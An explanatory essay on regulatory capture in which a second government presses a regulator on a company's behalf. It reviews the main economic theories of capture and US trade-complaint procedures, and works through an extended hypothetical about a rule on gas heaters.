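# Regulatory capture through governments acting for companies: how it happens and how to recognise it

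## What regulatory capture is, and how a second government can carry it

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on the people who make or enforce the rules. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney argued that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision and would lean further towards the railroads' view as it aged. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) points out that scholars have cited this letter ever since as proof of capture, although it proves only that Olney predicted it. In 1971 the economist George Stigler turned the idea into a theory, writing that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the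 industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes this line in arguing against special laws for new technologies.

Familiar examples of regulatory capture involve two parties, a company and its regulator. Chary (2024), in *Employee Grievance Redressal and Corporate Ethics*, recounts one from American aviation. An inspector at the Federal Aviation Administration warned in 2003 of fatigue cracks in Southwest Airlines planes. Nothing happened until 2007, because a senior inspector was close to the airline's managers. Agency staff also told the airline of inspections in advance.

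A company can also ask another government to press the regulator on its behalf. This may be the government of its home country, a member state with a vote in a shared legislature, or a federal authority that can override a state. Such a government often has its own reasons to agree, so pressure that looks like a favour to the company may be ordinary policy.

### Two definitions and an invented case

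In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of corporate influence on American AI policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define capture by two conditions. A policy outcome must go against the public interest, and it must result from industry influencing policymakers through particular mechanisms. A bad policy that no company influenced is therefore not capture, and neither is successful lobbying that leaves the public no worse off.

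The economist Ernesto Dal Bó had defined regulatory capture more broadly in a 2006 review. His broad sense, as Dickinson quotes it, covers any way in which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". His narrow sense covers only regulated monopolies that end up manipulating the agencies set over them. Neither definition mentions harm, but some readers add it. Igan and Lambert (2019), in *Bank Lobbying*, cite the same review for the view that captured regulators act primarily in the industry's interest rather than the public's.

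Suppose a company in country A, one of many that make gas heaters, sells them in country B. Country B's safety authority drafts a rule requiring an independent laboratory to test every new model. The company asks country A's trade ministry for help, the ministry objects to the rule, and the authority settles for a test by the manufacturer.

If the laboratories would have found faulty valves that manufacturers miss, the concession leads to more house fires and is capture under both Wei and colleagues' definition and Dal Bó's broad one. If instead the heaters already pass an equivalent independent test in country A, the second test would have raised prices and found nothing, so people in country B gain from its removal. This is still capture under Dal Bó's broad definition, because a special interest has changed what a state does, but not under Wei and colleagues'. Dal Bó's narrow definition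 excludes both cases because the company is not a monopoly. There is also no capture if the authority dropped the laboratory test for its own reasons before the ministry objected.

The advantage of the broad definition is that a researcher can establish influence without first settling what the public interest is. That is hard to settle, as Wei and colleagues found when they collected 14 different goals for AI regulation from 17 interviews. But the harm condition is worth including despite this difficulty when governments press one another, because otherwise every successful trade negotiation on behalf of an exporter would count as capture.

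Carpenter and Moss use a stricter definition still. It requires industry, by its own intent and action, to direct regulation away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly". One objection about heaters would not meet it. Proof that the company gained would not be enough either, since a company can gain from a regulator's mistake, from coincidence, or from a rule that serves the public well.

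### Strong and weak capture, and too little regulation as well as too much

Capture comes in degrees. In weak capture, as Carpenter and Moss use the term, special interests reduce a rule's benefit to the public, but it is still better off with the rule than without it. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule, or with a wholly new rule and agency.

Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book, express this as arithmetic. Let B be the benefits of a rule, K its costs, and C what capture takes away, in lost benefits or added costs. A rule is worth having if B − K reaches some cutoff η. Capture is strong when B − K − C falls below that cutoff, and weak otherwise. Suppose the heater rule brings benefits of 100 million a year at a cost of 60 million, and the cutoff is zero. If the concession to the company costs the public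 25 million, the rule still yields 15 million and the capture is weak. If it costs 50 million, the rule leaves country B 10 million worse off and the capture is strong.

On this measure, the strength of capture doesn't depend only on how much control industry has. Capture can be weak even if an industry gets most of what it wants from a very valuable rule, and a small distortion can be strong capture if it ruins a rule that was barely worth having. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. They use the distinction mainly against Stigler's followers, who tended to treat any capture as a reason to deregulate, and argue that repairing a weakly captured rule makes more sense than abolishing it.

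Stigler was mainly concerned with capture in which established firms obtain strict rules, such as licences, that keep newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms make rules weaker or enforcement laxer than the public interest calls for. In one of their examples, two federal banking agencies issued rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s that stopped state mortgage laws from applying to national banks and federal thrifts (savings banks). They also mention banks that choose the least rigorous regulator. Both are early examples of something close to the indirect route, since in each a second authority gives a company relief from the first.

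In a chapter of the same book, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argues that the word "capture" has lost its meaning if firms now mostly want to weaken regulation and no longer try to use it against competitors. Moss and Carpenter agree with him about the trend but keep the word. That seems right, because the harm to the public does not depend on whether a firm profits from a rule or from its absence. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also feared weak or missing AI rules more than excessive ones.

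The test for strong capture works less well for corrosive capture, however, because it compares a distorted rule with no rule. If country A's ministry gets the heater rule blocked, the public loses the full 40 million that the rule would have yielded. Yet the outcome is the same as having no rule, so it sits exactly at the cutoff and does not count as strong. For blocked rules, the forgone benefit, B − K, is the more useful figure. Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation by elected legislators is less likely to be capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters can approve or punish the legislators at repeated elections.

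### Why taking part is not capture

Regulators need to hear from companies, which know how their products work and what a rule would cost. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially in a technical field like AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that interest groups have a legitimate right to argue for themselves, and that capture, as it describes it, need not involve corruption.

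Dickinson notes that dominant technology firms have strong incentives to describe problems in ways that favour rules they can easily satisfy. But the political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, showed that in complex fields a regulator who honestly pursues the public interest may have to rely on industry's information and make decisions that look pro-industry. Those decisions may still be better for the public than the alternatives, a ban or no regulation at all.

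Two historical studies in the same volume show how easily observers misread such results. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the broadcast spectrum, and later writers attributed the decision to quiet influence by established broadcasters who feared competition. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence of improper pressure in the record. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision. Christopher Carrigan studied the Minerals Management Service, the American offshore drilling regulator that became a common example of capture after the Gulf oil spill of 2010. He found industry influence, but also found that voters and elected legislators had pushed the agency towards the industry and had given it aims that could conflict. This matters for proxy governments because politicians who want drilling revenue or jobs will press for what the drillers want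 whether or not a driller asks.

### Three parties and two links

Wei and colleagues sort industry influence into 15 channels, which the table below groups into families. The first four families act on policymakers directly, and the last acts on someone who then influences policymakers.

| Family | Channels |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy, such as lobbying and testimony; procedural obstruction, such as repeated lawsuits |
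| Incentive shaping | Donations, gifts and bribes; private threats; the revolving door between industry and government jobs |
| Information capture | Agenda-setting; information management, which includes withholding facts; information overload |
| Cultural capture | Group identity; relationship networks; status |
| Indirect capture | Academics and think tanks; private regulators, such as auditors and standards bodies; public relations; the media |

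The intermediaries do not include governments, which is understandable in a study of American policy, where government is what companies are trying to influence. To add one, it helps to name three parties. The company wants a rule changed. The target regulator is the authority or legislature responsible for that rule. The proxy government is a government, or part of one, that presses the target regulator for what the company wants, whether or not it has reasons of its own. One link runs from the company to the proxy government, and another from the proxy government to the target regulator.

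A company can use any of the direct channels in the table to influence its proxy, and Wei and colleagues note that companies use them on intermediaries. A government acting as proxy can then influence the target in ways that a professor or a newspaper cannot.

One advantage a government has over a company is legal standing. Only member governments can bring a dispute at the World Trade Organization, and only national ministers vote in the Council of the European Union, so a company with no government acting for it cannot use either forum, even if it has a good legal argument.

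A government can also make bigger threats than a company can. Carpenter and Moss mention models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but gives in because it fears political or legal retaliation by industry. A heater company can threaten to sue or to leave the market, while its government can threaten tariffs on country B's cheese. The cheese makers, who have no view on heaters, then have a reason to ask their own government to drop the rule, so the safety authority now has opponents at home.

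A government can also claim to speak for a public. Country A's ministry will talk of jobs and fair treatment for its exporters, and the claim may be true. This claim gives the authority in country B a respectable reason to yield, since conceding to a friendly government looks better than conceding to a manufacturer. It also complicates the definition of capture, because there are now two publics. Weaker heater rules may help workers in country A but harm households in country B. The sensible reference point is the public that the target regulator exists to protect, with gains elsewhere counted separately. A rule can therefore be captured even if the proxy government served its own citizens faithfully.

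The extra link also makes causes harder to trace. Economists call one party a principal and another its agent when the first relies on the second to act for it but cannot fully observe what it does. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* applies the idea to Congress, as principal, and the agencies to which it delegates power. A company that turns to a ministry is in a similar position to Congress. The ministry also answers to other people, and it may press the company's case half-heartedly or trade it away for something it wants more.

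### What the company contributes

The same objection from country A's ministry could have three quite different histories.

The company may direct or pay the government. In that case, the ministry acts because of a bribe, a donation or a promised job, and would otherwise have left the heater rule alone. Openly buying a government's help is probably uncommon, at least in the United States, where Moss and Carpenter think unspoken exchanges through campaign contributions and the revolving door are far more typical. Igan and Lambert also distinguish capture from corruption, which usually involves illegal means.

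The company may instead supply the government with facts and drafts. The ministry already cares somewhat about exporters, but it has a small staff and a long list of complaints about foreign rules. The company brings a legal analysis, an estimate of lost sales and a draft of the objection. This help is a bureaucratic subsidy because it reduces the work the government must do to act, and so it affects which complaints the government takes up. Igan and Lambert describe bank lobbyists giving much the same help at home by providing policy research, drafting and amending bills, and helping agencies write complicated rules. In such a case the ministry pursues its own aim, but the company may have chosen the target and the wording.

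Finally, the government may already share the company's aim. If the ministry opposes duplicate testing everywhere and would have objected without hearing from the company, then the company benefits from a policy it did not cause, and even a bad result for country B is not capture. However, regulators can absorb an industry's outlook so thoroughly that they sincerely believe advancing its agenda serves the public, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. If companies spent years persuading the ministry that foreign safety rules are disguised protectionism, they are partly responsible for its view. Carpenter and Moss would accept this as capture only with evidence that the firms deliberately tried to shape opinion for their own benefit and that the public suffered as a result.

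These histories differ in what the government would have done without the company. A government that was paid would have done nothing, one that was subsidised might have acted later or more mildly, and one that already shared the company's aim would have done the same thing. Real cases mix these histories. For example, a ministry may start from sincere conviction and come to depend on a company's lawyers for the details. The objection that country B receives will read the same whichever history produced it.

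Companies have several routes to a second government:

- A company can ask its home government for a trade complaint against a foreign rule, which in the United States may proceed under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the provision that lets the US Trade Representative investigate and retaliate against foreign practices.
- A home government can press another jurisdiction directly, as the United States pressed the European Union over its digital and AI rules in 2025 and 2026.
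- Within the European Union, a national government can carry a company's position into negotiations over a common law.
- In a federation, a company can seek preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, or can turn to state governments for help against a federal rule.
- In international bodies where states hold the seats, a government can give company staff a place in its delegation.
- A state that buys from a company, invests in it or promotes it abroad can take up the company's cause to protect its own stake.

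## Economic theories of capture, and why lobbying through another government can pay

A company that can get what it wants from a regulator directly has little reason to involve a second government. Scholars developed the main theories of capture to explain how firms influence regulators in their own countries. These theories also suggest why a foreign company is often in a weaker position than a domestic one, and what the foreign company's home government can do to help.

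### Ageing agencies, willing railroads and small groups

In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that American regulatory commissions become captured as they pass through gestation, youth, maturity and old age. Public anger produces a law, and the new agency starts work with some zeal. The campaigners then lose interest, while the regulated firms continue to deal with the agency every day. Its staff come to depend on the firms' cooperation and end up mainly protecting them. Olney had predicted much the same for the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1892. If Bernstein was right, agencies should resist industry when they are young and give in as they age.

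The historian Gabriel Kolko doubted that there had been much early resistance. In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) he argued that large firms promoted much of the federal regulation of the early twentieth century because mergers had failed to protect them from competition. *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) applied the argument to the Interstate Commerce Commission. The railroads had repeatedly agreed on rates and then broken the agreements. According to Kolko, many of their leaders wanted a federal commission to keep rates stable and protect the railroads from hostile state legislatures. This makes the railroads an early example of an industry turning to a higher government for relief from lower ones. However, evidence that railroad managers wanted a law doesn't prove that the law harmed the public.

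Neither writer fully explained why an industry could defeat a much larger public. The economist Mancur Olson offered a reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule costs each of 10 million households 5 a year and brings each of five firms 8 million. The households lose 50 million in total, while the firms gain only 40 million. But no household will spend an afternoon fighting over 5, especially since it would benefit equally if somebody else did the work. A firm with 8 million at stake will hire lawyers even if the other four contribute nothing. Olson's theory predicts that small groups with a lot at stake per member will often beat large groups with more at stake overall.

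### Stigler's market for regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, combined Olson's reasoning with an account of what industries want from the state. He listed cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitutes (butter producers want to suppress margarine) and legally enforced prices. Cash subsidies draw new firms into the industry to collect a share, which makes the subsidies less attractive to existing firms. Stigler used this to explain why American oil refiners obtained import quotas that cost the country at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. By his account, $2.5 billion in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry, but the existing refiners would have had to share it with newcomers. He expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. Critics now suspect AI companies that ask for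 licensing of the same motive.

Industries give politicians votes and resources, such as campaign contributions, in return for these favours. A politician who refuses ten large industries makes a determined enemy of each, while voters who lose a little from each favour seldom notice. Stigler concluded that criticising an agency for serving its industry was pointless unless the political support behind the agency changed.

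He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares, had not approved a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also noted that the number of federally licensed trucking firms had fallen for decades, even though their freight grew and over 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived each year.

Stigler also compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railroad hauls were longer and so faced less competition from trucks, and where more highways had a good surface. All three relationships were statistically significant. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the train, but 14,000 pounds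 if it served only one.

The Texas and Louisiana rule has no obvious public purpose. The national pattern is weaker evidence of capture, because a state that cared only about protecting its roads would also allow heavier trucks on better roads. The farmers' influence shows that the railroads did not get everything they wanted.

Stigler's second test asked whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier. Every statistically significant estimate had the sign he expected, but over half of the estimates were not significant, and he admitted the results were not robust. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) called the economists' version of capture the most promising theory available but found substantial weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it.

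### Why industry gets less than everything

Stigler wrote as if one group wins the political contest and taxes everyone else. Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) formalised this idea but reached a different conclusion. In his model, the regulator wants the largest possible political majority, so it weighs the support it gains from an industry against the opposition it provokes among consumers.

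Peltzman predicts that a government-run cartel will earn its members less than a perfectly organised private one, and that consumers will get something even when industry does well. Suppose an industry's profits would be highest at a price of 20. Raising the price from 19 to 20 would add almost nothing to profits, so the industry would have little reason to thank the regulator. Consumers would still pay the full increase, and some would object. The regulator is therefore better off keeping the price below 20.

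The model also predicts that regulation will favour producers more in slumps and consumers more in booms. Politicians should find it most attractive to regulate industries that are either monopolies or highly competitive, because that is where they can move the price furthest towards the politically best level. This might explain why governments regulated both railroads and taxis, but Peltzman acknowledged that it doesn't explain why they left so many competitive shops and factories alone.

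According to ProMarket (2022), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Peltzman also reread Stigler's earlier work with Claire Friedland, which had found no evidence that regulation lowered electricity prices for consumers. He pointed out that their estimates showed no effect in 1912 but prices about 10 per cent lower in 1937. That fits his prediction that consumers should gain from regulation as an industry grows and its costs fall.

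A foreign company is at a disadvantage in Peltzman's model because its owners and most of its workers can't vote in the country that makes the rule, so the regulator loses few votes by ignoring them. The company can still spend money on influence, but it will usually also need local allies.

### A regulator that hides what it knows

Stigler and Peltzman said little about how an agency could favour an industry if the legislature above it objected. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) offers an explanation based on hidden information. In its model, Congress pays a firm and relies on reports from the agency that supervises the firm.

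Only the firm always knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive, but the agency sometimes finds out. In the fuller working-paper version, Laffont and Tirole (1988) assume that the agency can't invent evidence but can claim to have found nothing. If the technology is cheap and the agency keeps quiet, Congress pays the firm too much and the firm keeps the difference. The firm can reward the agency for its silence, for example with future jobs, although these rewards cost the firm more than they are worth to the agency.

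Suppose silence is worth 30 to the firm, and every 1 of benefit to the agency costs the firm 1.50. The firm can then give the agency at most 20. Congress can either pay the agency 20 for the evidence or make silence worth less to the firm, for example by covering more of the firm's actual costs. A low-cost technology then brings the firm less extra profit, but the firm also has less reason to cut costs.

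Laffont and Tirole therefore predict that legislatures will respond to the danger of capture by reducing interest groups' stake in regulation, even though this sometimes reduces efficiency. They also predict that an interest group has more power when it wants information hidden than when it wants it revealed. They assume that Congress wants to maximise total welfare, so only the agency can be captured in their model. They concede that this is a simplification, because interest groups lobby legislators too.

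### Airlines and trucking as a test

Congress later reduced regulation in two of the industries that Stigler had used as examples. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes and fares, although most established airlines had opposed it. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 removed much of the federal control over entry and rates in trucking, despite opposition from the industry's main association and the Teamsters, the drivers' union.

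The deregulation of airlines and trucking fits poorly with Bernstein's theory, according to which the Civil Aeronautics Board, then 40 years old, should have been firmly on the airlines' side. Instead its chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, began loosening its controls before Congress acted. Deregulation also fits poorly with Kolko's theory, because the industries opposed it. Olson's theory explains trucking better than airlines. Trucking firms' customers included large manufacturers and retailers with good reason to organise, whereas most airline passengers had only a few fares at stake.

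Stigler's theory has the most trouble explaining the deregulation of airlines and trucking. A critique in ProMarket calls his statistics crude and argues that his claims were "quickly overtaken by events". Peltzman's version can explain part of the deregulation. In his model, the political reward for regulating an industry depends on how much surplus there is to share out. Airlines that couldn't compete on fares had competed with extra flights and better meals, which used up much of the profit that high fares were supposed to protect, so by 1978 there was less left to defend. The model doesn't explain trucking well, because trucking firms were still paying substantial sums for operating licences shortly before the reform, which suggests that regulation still protected their profits. The 1980 trucking act also passed during a recession, when Peltzman's theory would predict more protection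 for producers.

In Laffont and Tirole's terms, abolishing control over entry is an extreme way of lowering the stakes, since an agency can't sell a favour it no longer controls. But their model doesn't explain why Congress acted in 1978 and not ten years earlier. The theories are best read as describing advantages that industry usually has, which politicians can overcome when they find a popular cause.

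### What it costs to buy a government's help

Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman built a model that puts a price on political influence. In *Protection For Sale*, Grossman and Helpman (1992), whose journal version appeared in 1994, describe industry groups that offer a government contributions in return for tariffs or other trade measures. The government chooses the policy that maximises

C + aW

where C now stands for contributions, W is the welfare of the government's own public, and a is the weight it places on that welfare. If a is 2, the government will accept a policy that costs its public 100 only if contributions rise by more than 200. A government that cares only about money has an a of zero, and a very high a describes one that is almost impossible to buy.

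When tariffs are the only available policy, the model gives a formula for the tariff t on each product, which Ederington and Minier (2008), in *Reconsidering the empirical evidence on the Grossman-Helpman model of endogenous protection*, set out as

t/(1 + t) = [(I − α)/(a + α)] × (z/e)

Here I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if not, α is the share of the population that belongs to some lobby, z is domestic output divided by imports, and e measures how strongly imports respond to their price. Suppose half the population belongs to lobbies, domestic output is four times imports, and e is 2. An industry with a lobby then gets a tariff of about 67 per cent if a = 2, and about 2 per cent if a = 50.

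Economists have used data on trade barriers to estimate *a*, the weight a government puts on welfare relative to contributions. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, used American non-tariff barriers in 1983 and data on campaign contributions. They found that the government gave welfare a weight of about 0.98 and contributions about 0.02, which implies an *a* of roughly 50 to 70, depending on how they converted barriers into tariffs. Kishore Gawande and Usree Bandyopadhyay (2000) also studied American barriers, and the coefficients that Ederington and Minier report from their work imply an *a* of around 3,000.

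These numbers are surprising in a model that treats trade protection as something governments sell. If they are right, an American lobby had to offer at least $50 for each $1 that its protection cost the public as a whole. Goldberg and Maggi note that American barriers were fairly low, covering on average 13 per cent of imports in their data, and that the model can explain low barriers only if the government gives a lot of weight to welfare. They could still reject the hypothesis that it gave no weight to contributions.

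There are also reasons to distrust the estimates. Ederington and Minier note that every industry in the data made contributions, so researchers had to choose a cutoff for calling an industry organised. The model predicts subsidised imports in industries without a lobby, but the industries researchers put in this group still received protection. If governments can also subsidise production directly, the basic model predicts no tariffs at all. In *Can we obtain realistic parameter estimates for the 'protection for sale' model?* (2006), Mitra, Thomakos and Ulubasoglu treated all owners of industry-specific assets as organised and obtained more realistic estimates from American and Turkish data. Data on contributions also miss influence that works through information or future jobs. In *The Political Economy of Trade Policy* (2003), Gawande and Krishna reviewed this research and, despite the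 puzzles, found convincing evidence that politics shapes trade policy, which is a safer conclusion than any particular value of a.

### A threat that no one had to buy

The same model shows why a second government can be useful. Suppose a rule in country B is worth 300 a year to B's public and costs a company from country A 100 a year, and that B's government has an a of 2.

If B drops the rule, its public loses 300, so its government would want more than 600 in contributions. The company would save only 100, so it won't pay more than that and can't buy the change. On the published estimates of a, the most it would pay falls far short of what the government would want.

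The company's own government sees the rule differently. Its public includes the company's owners and workers, so removing the rule adds 100 to the welfare it cares about. The 300 that B's public would lose doesn't enter its calculation at all. Country A's government therefore wants the rule gone even if the company pays it nothing. (If foreigners own half of the company, A should count less than 100, but the reasoning is the same.)

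A's government now threatens a tariff that would cost country B 400 a year. If B believes the threat, it drops the rule, because it would lose 400 by keeping it and only 300 by dropping it. B's public loses 300, A's public gains 100, and the world is 200 worse off.

The weight a that B's government puts on its public's welfare does not affect its decision to give in. A high a makes the government hard to bribe, but giving in and facing the tariff would both hurt the public, so a applies equally to both sides of the comparison. Even a government that could not be bribed would therefore give in. If the high estimates of a are right, they are reassuring about contributions, but a high a does not protect against threats from other governments.

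Now suppose the rule is worth only 60 to B's public. The company still can't buy its removal, because B's government would want more than 120. The same threat gets it removed, and this time the world gains 40. The table shows how the results depend on the rule's value to B's public, assuming that the rule costs the company 100 and that B believes the threat.

| Value of the rule to B's public | Contributions needed to remove it | Can the company buy its removal? | Does the threat of 400 remove it? | Effect on the world if it goes |
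|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | Yes | Yes | Gain of 60 |
| 60 | 120 | No | Yes | Gain of 40 |
| 300 | 600 | No | Yes | Loss of 200 |
| 500 | 1,000 | No | No | Loss of 400 |

A government facing a credible threat of 400 will drop any rule worth less than 400, but dropping the rule benefits the world only if the rule is worth less than 100. The threat's success is therefore very weak evidence of whether the rule was good.

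Foreign companies can also have a fair grievance, as in the case of 60. If the company belonged to country B, B's government would count the company's 100 and drop the rule without being paid, because B's public as a whole would gain. It keeps the rule only because the cost falls on foreigners, and a home government that objects is correcting this bias. Still, dropping the rule leaves B's households, whom B's regulator exists to protect, 60 worse off.

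A negotiated exchange would avoid this. Country A could offer B a concession on something else that is worth 80 to B and costs A 80, leaving both countries 20 better off. No such exchange is possible when the rule is worth 300 to B, because A would have to give up more than 300 to gain 100. If both sides value the concession equally, voluntary bargains remove only rules that cost more than they are worth, whereas threats can also remove rules that are worth more than they cost.

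### When country B should believe the threat

Tariffs usually also hurt the country that imposes them. Ossa and Redding (2026) explain in *The Economics of Tariffs* that tariffs distort prices for that country's consumers and producers, although a large country can gain by improving the terms on which it trades. Suppose carrying out the threat would cost country A 30 a year.

If the threat works, A never loses the 30. But if B refuses, A has to choose between imposing the tariff, which loses it 30, and backing down, which loses it nothing. In a single dispute where the tariff wouldn't change B's mind, A does better to back down. B can predict this and ignore the threat.

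The threat becomes more believable if B would give in once the tariff was in force, because A might then lose 30 in the first year and gain 100 in every later year. B would have good reason to give in, since it would be losing 400 a year to keep a rule worth 300, but it might hold out, hoping that A would drop the tariff first.

Carrying out the threat can also help A in later disputes. If it raised A's chance of winning a later dispute of the same size by 50 percentage points, that would be worth 50 to A, more than the tariff costs. A country with many such disputes therefore has more reason to carry out a threat than a country with one.

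Some people in country A may also want the tariff for its own sake. If it falls on B's cheese, A's cheese makers will gain, even though A as a whole loses 30. If A's government also has an a of 2, it would impose the tariff in return for contributions of more than 60 from the cheese makers, whatever happened to the rule. Their lobbying makes the heater company's threat more credible, although they have no interest in heaters.

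Other people will oppose the tariff. If B would retaliate in a way that costs A another 100 a year, carrying out the threat would cost A 130 a year, so it looks much less likely. A's exporters would bear much of that cost and have reason to object. *Heterogeneous Districts, Interests, and Trade Policy* (Gawande, Pinto and Pinto, 2025) puts exporters at the centre of its model of American trade policy for a similar reason, because they offset demands for protection.

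B doesn't need to be certain that A will act. If the rule is worth 300, B should give in when it thinks the chance of a tariff costing 400 is above 75 per cent. If the rule is worth 60, a chance above 15 per cent is enough. A can therefore use a doubtful threat to remove rules of little value, but needs a highly credible one to remove very valuable rules. In this example, a stronger reputation for carrying out threats lets a country do more harm.

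Country A can make a given threat more effective by choosing whom it hurts. A tariff that falls on a few large exporters in B creates the kind of small, motivated group that Olson described. If these exporters would bear the whole cost of the tariff and would contribute up to that amount to avoid it, then with a = 2, a threat costing slightly more than 200 would be enough to remove the rule worth 300. Their contributions would make up the difference.

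### What the company adds

In the basic example, country A's government pursues the interests of its own public and ignores everyone else's, as many people expect a trade ministry to do. Nobody has captured it. A company can therefore get what it wants through a government that has taken no money from it, and investigators who look only for contributions may find nothing. Whether the outcome is capture still depends on whether the company caused the threat.

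The company may often have influenced country A's ministry by supplying information. The ministry probably learned from the company that the rule costs 100. Laffont and Tirole's point about hidden information applies here, because the company knows its own costs, and it gains if the ministry overestimates them. If the true cost is 20, a ministry that knew this would have little reason to start a dispute that might cost its public 30 a year. If the company misleads the ministry into going ahead, the public in A may be worse off, as well as the public in B. By contrast, a ministry that knows the true figure and presses the case anyway, in return for contributions, has been bought in the way Grossman and Helpman describe.

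There is little direct evidence on how often each of these happens. Goldberg and Maggi considered testing a later model by Grossman and Helpman in which governments negotiate tariffs with one another, but decided against it because they would have needed data on lobbying and contributions in the rest of the world, which they thought extremely hard to obtain. The estimates of *a* therefore describe how one government responded to domestic industries and don't measure how much of its pressure on other governments came from companies.

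A bureaucratic subsidy also matters more when a ministry has many good cases to choose from. A ministry might know of 50 foreign rules that harm its firms but be able to challenge only five. If all 50 challenges would serve its public, it has no strong reason to object to companies influencing the choice. The political scientist Ryan Brutger has modelled such subsidies as "litigation contributions".

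## Trade complaints that firms ask their home government to bring

Brutger's model concerns disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which only governments can bring. Most of the evidence on how companies persuade a government to bring one comes from the United States, where the government publishes a yearly list of foreign trade barriers and companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying.

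### From a complaint to a case

An American company that loses sales because of a foreign testing rule can report the rule to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements and brings trade cases for the United States. The law requires USTR to publish the National Trade Estimate, an annual report on significant foreign barriers to American exports and investment. Companies and trade associations submit comments beforehand. The National Foreign Trade Council's *2026 National Trade Estimate (NTE) Comments* (2025) covers barriers country by country, with about 16 pages on the European Union and 18 on India. The Consumer Technology Association's comments list measures on artificial intelligence among the barriers it wants USTR to address.

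USTR (2026) sent the latest edition to the president and Congress in March 2026. It covers 63 markets and defines barriers broadly, as government measures that "distort or undermine fair competition", according to *Impact of reciprocal trade agreements examined in annual trade barrier report*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In its *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report*, the American consumer group Public Citizen objects that USTR has for years included policies that aren't openly discriminatory. The group's *National Trade Estimate Report* page gives kosher and halal dietary standards as an example. An entry in the report therefore shows that the US government has noticed a complaint, but doesn't show that the foreign rule is protectionist.

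An entry also does not commit the government to act. Officials usually begin by asking the other country to change the rule. If that fails, the government has two formal routes.

A company can petition the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to investigate a foreign government's trade practice under Section 301 of the Trade Act. USTR has 45 days to decide whether to investigate, and it can also open an investigation without a petition. It must consult the foreign government, and it normally has a year to decide whether the practice is unfair and burdens American commerce. If it finds both, it can impose tariffs or other restrictions. The same agency therefore investigates the complaint, judges it and chooses the penalty. Where the practice may break a trade agreement, the law directs USTR to use that agreement's dispute procedure, which is often the WTO's.

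A WTO case starts with a request for consultations. If the talks fail, the complaining government can ask for a panel, usually of three trade specialists, to decide whether the disputed rule breaks WTO agreements. A government that loses gets a "reasonable period" to comply, and if it doesn't, the winner can seek permission to retaliate. The WTO doesn't penalise the loser for the time before it complies, so a government with a weak case can still gain by delaying. Delay became easier in December 2019, when the Appellate Body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments. A losing government could then stall a ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body could no longer hear appeals.

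In the 1990s, Kodak accused Japan of protecting Kodak's rival Fuji in the market for photographic film. *Plaintiffs by Proxy* (Ryu and Stone, 2018) recounts that Kodak wanted the US government to press Japan directly. Japan preferred a WTO case because it would prevent the United States from retaliating on its own authority. The WTO panel rejected the American claims in 1998.

European companies have a similar right of petition under the EU's Trade Barriers Regulation, but most of the persuasion happens informally. *Boomerangs over Lac Léman* (Eckhardt and De Bièvre, 2015) cites research showing that only a very small share of American and European disputes begin with a formal petition.

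### How few complaints become cases

Ryu and Stone report that the National Trade Estimates from 1995 to 2011 contained over 8,000 paragraphs on barriers that appeared to break trade rules. The United States pursued 68 WTO cases in that time, fewer than one for every hundred paragraphs. The share of separate barriers that led to a case must be somewhat higher, because the same barrier can appear year after year, but it is still small enough that a company's main problem is getting officials to choose its complaint over others.

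Officials have good reasons to be selective about which complaints they bring. Ryu and Stone cite an estimate that an average case costs over $1 million in legal expenses. *Litigation for Sale* (Brutger 2023) puts USTR's entire 2013 budget at about $47.5 million, and the agency's first priority was negotiating new agreements. Governments also avoid cases that would damage relations with an ally or set a precedent that another country could use against them.

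### Lobbying and political contributions

Ryu and Stone treat companies as principals and USTR as their reluctant agent. Officials want to settle disputes quickly, while companies want them to hold out for good terms but can't observe the negotiations. If this is right, we would expect companies to use political pressure both to get a case started and to keep officials working on it.

To test the first part, Ryu and Stone used a dataset of foreign barriers that the political scientist Christina Davis had built from the National Trade Estimate. They extended it from 2004 to 2011 and matched each barrier with campaign contributions from the industry it affected. The average industry contributed $15.2 million a year. An industry that contributed $49.8 million, one standard deviation more, was 37 per cent more likely to get a WTO case. The base rate was very low, since the online appendix to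 *Plaintiffs by Proxy* shows that the government filed a case over a given barrier in a given year only about 0.4 per cent of the time. A 37 per cent increase would bring that to between 0.5 and 0.6 per cent.

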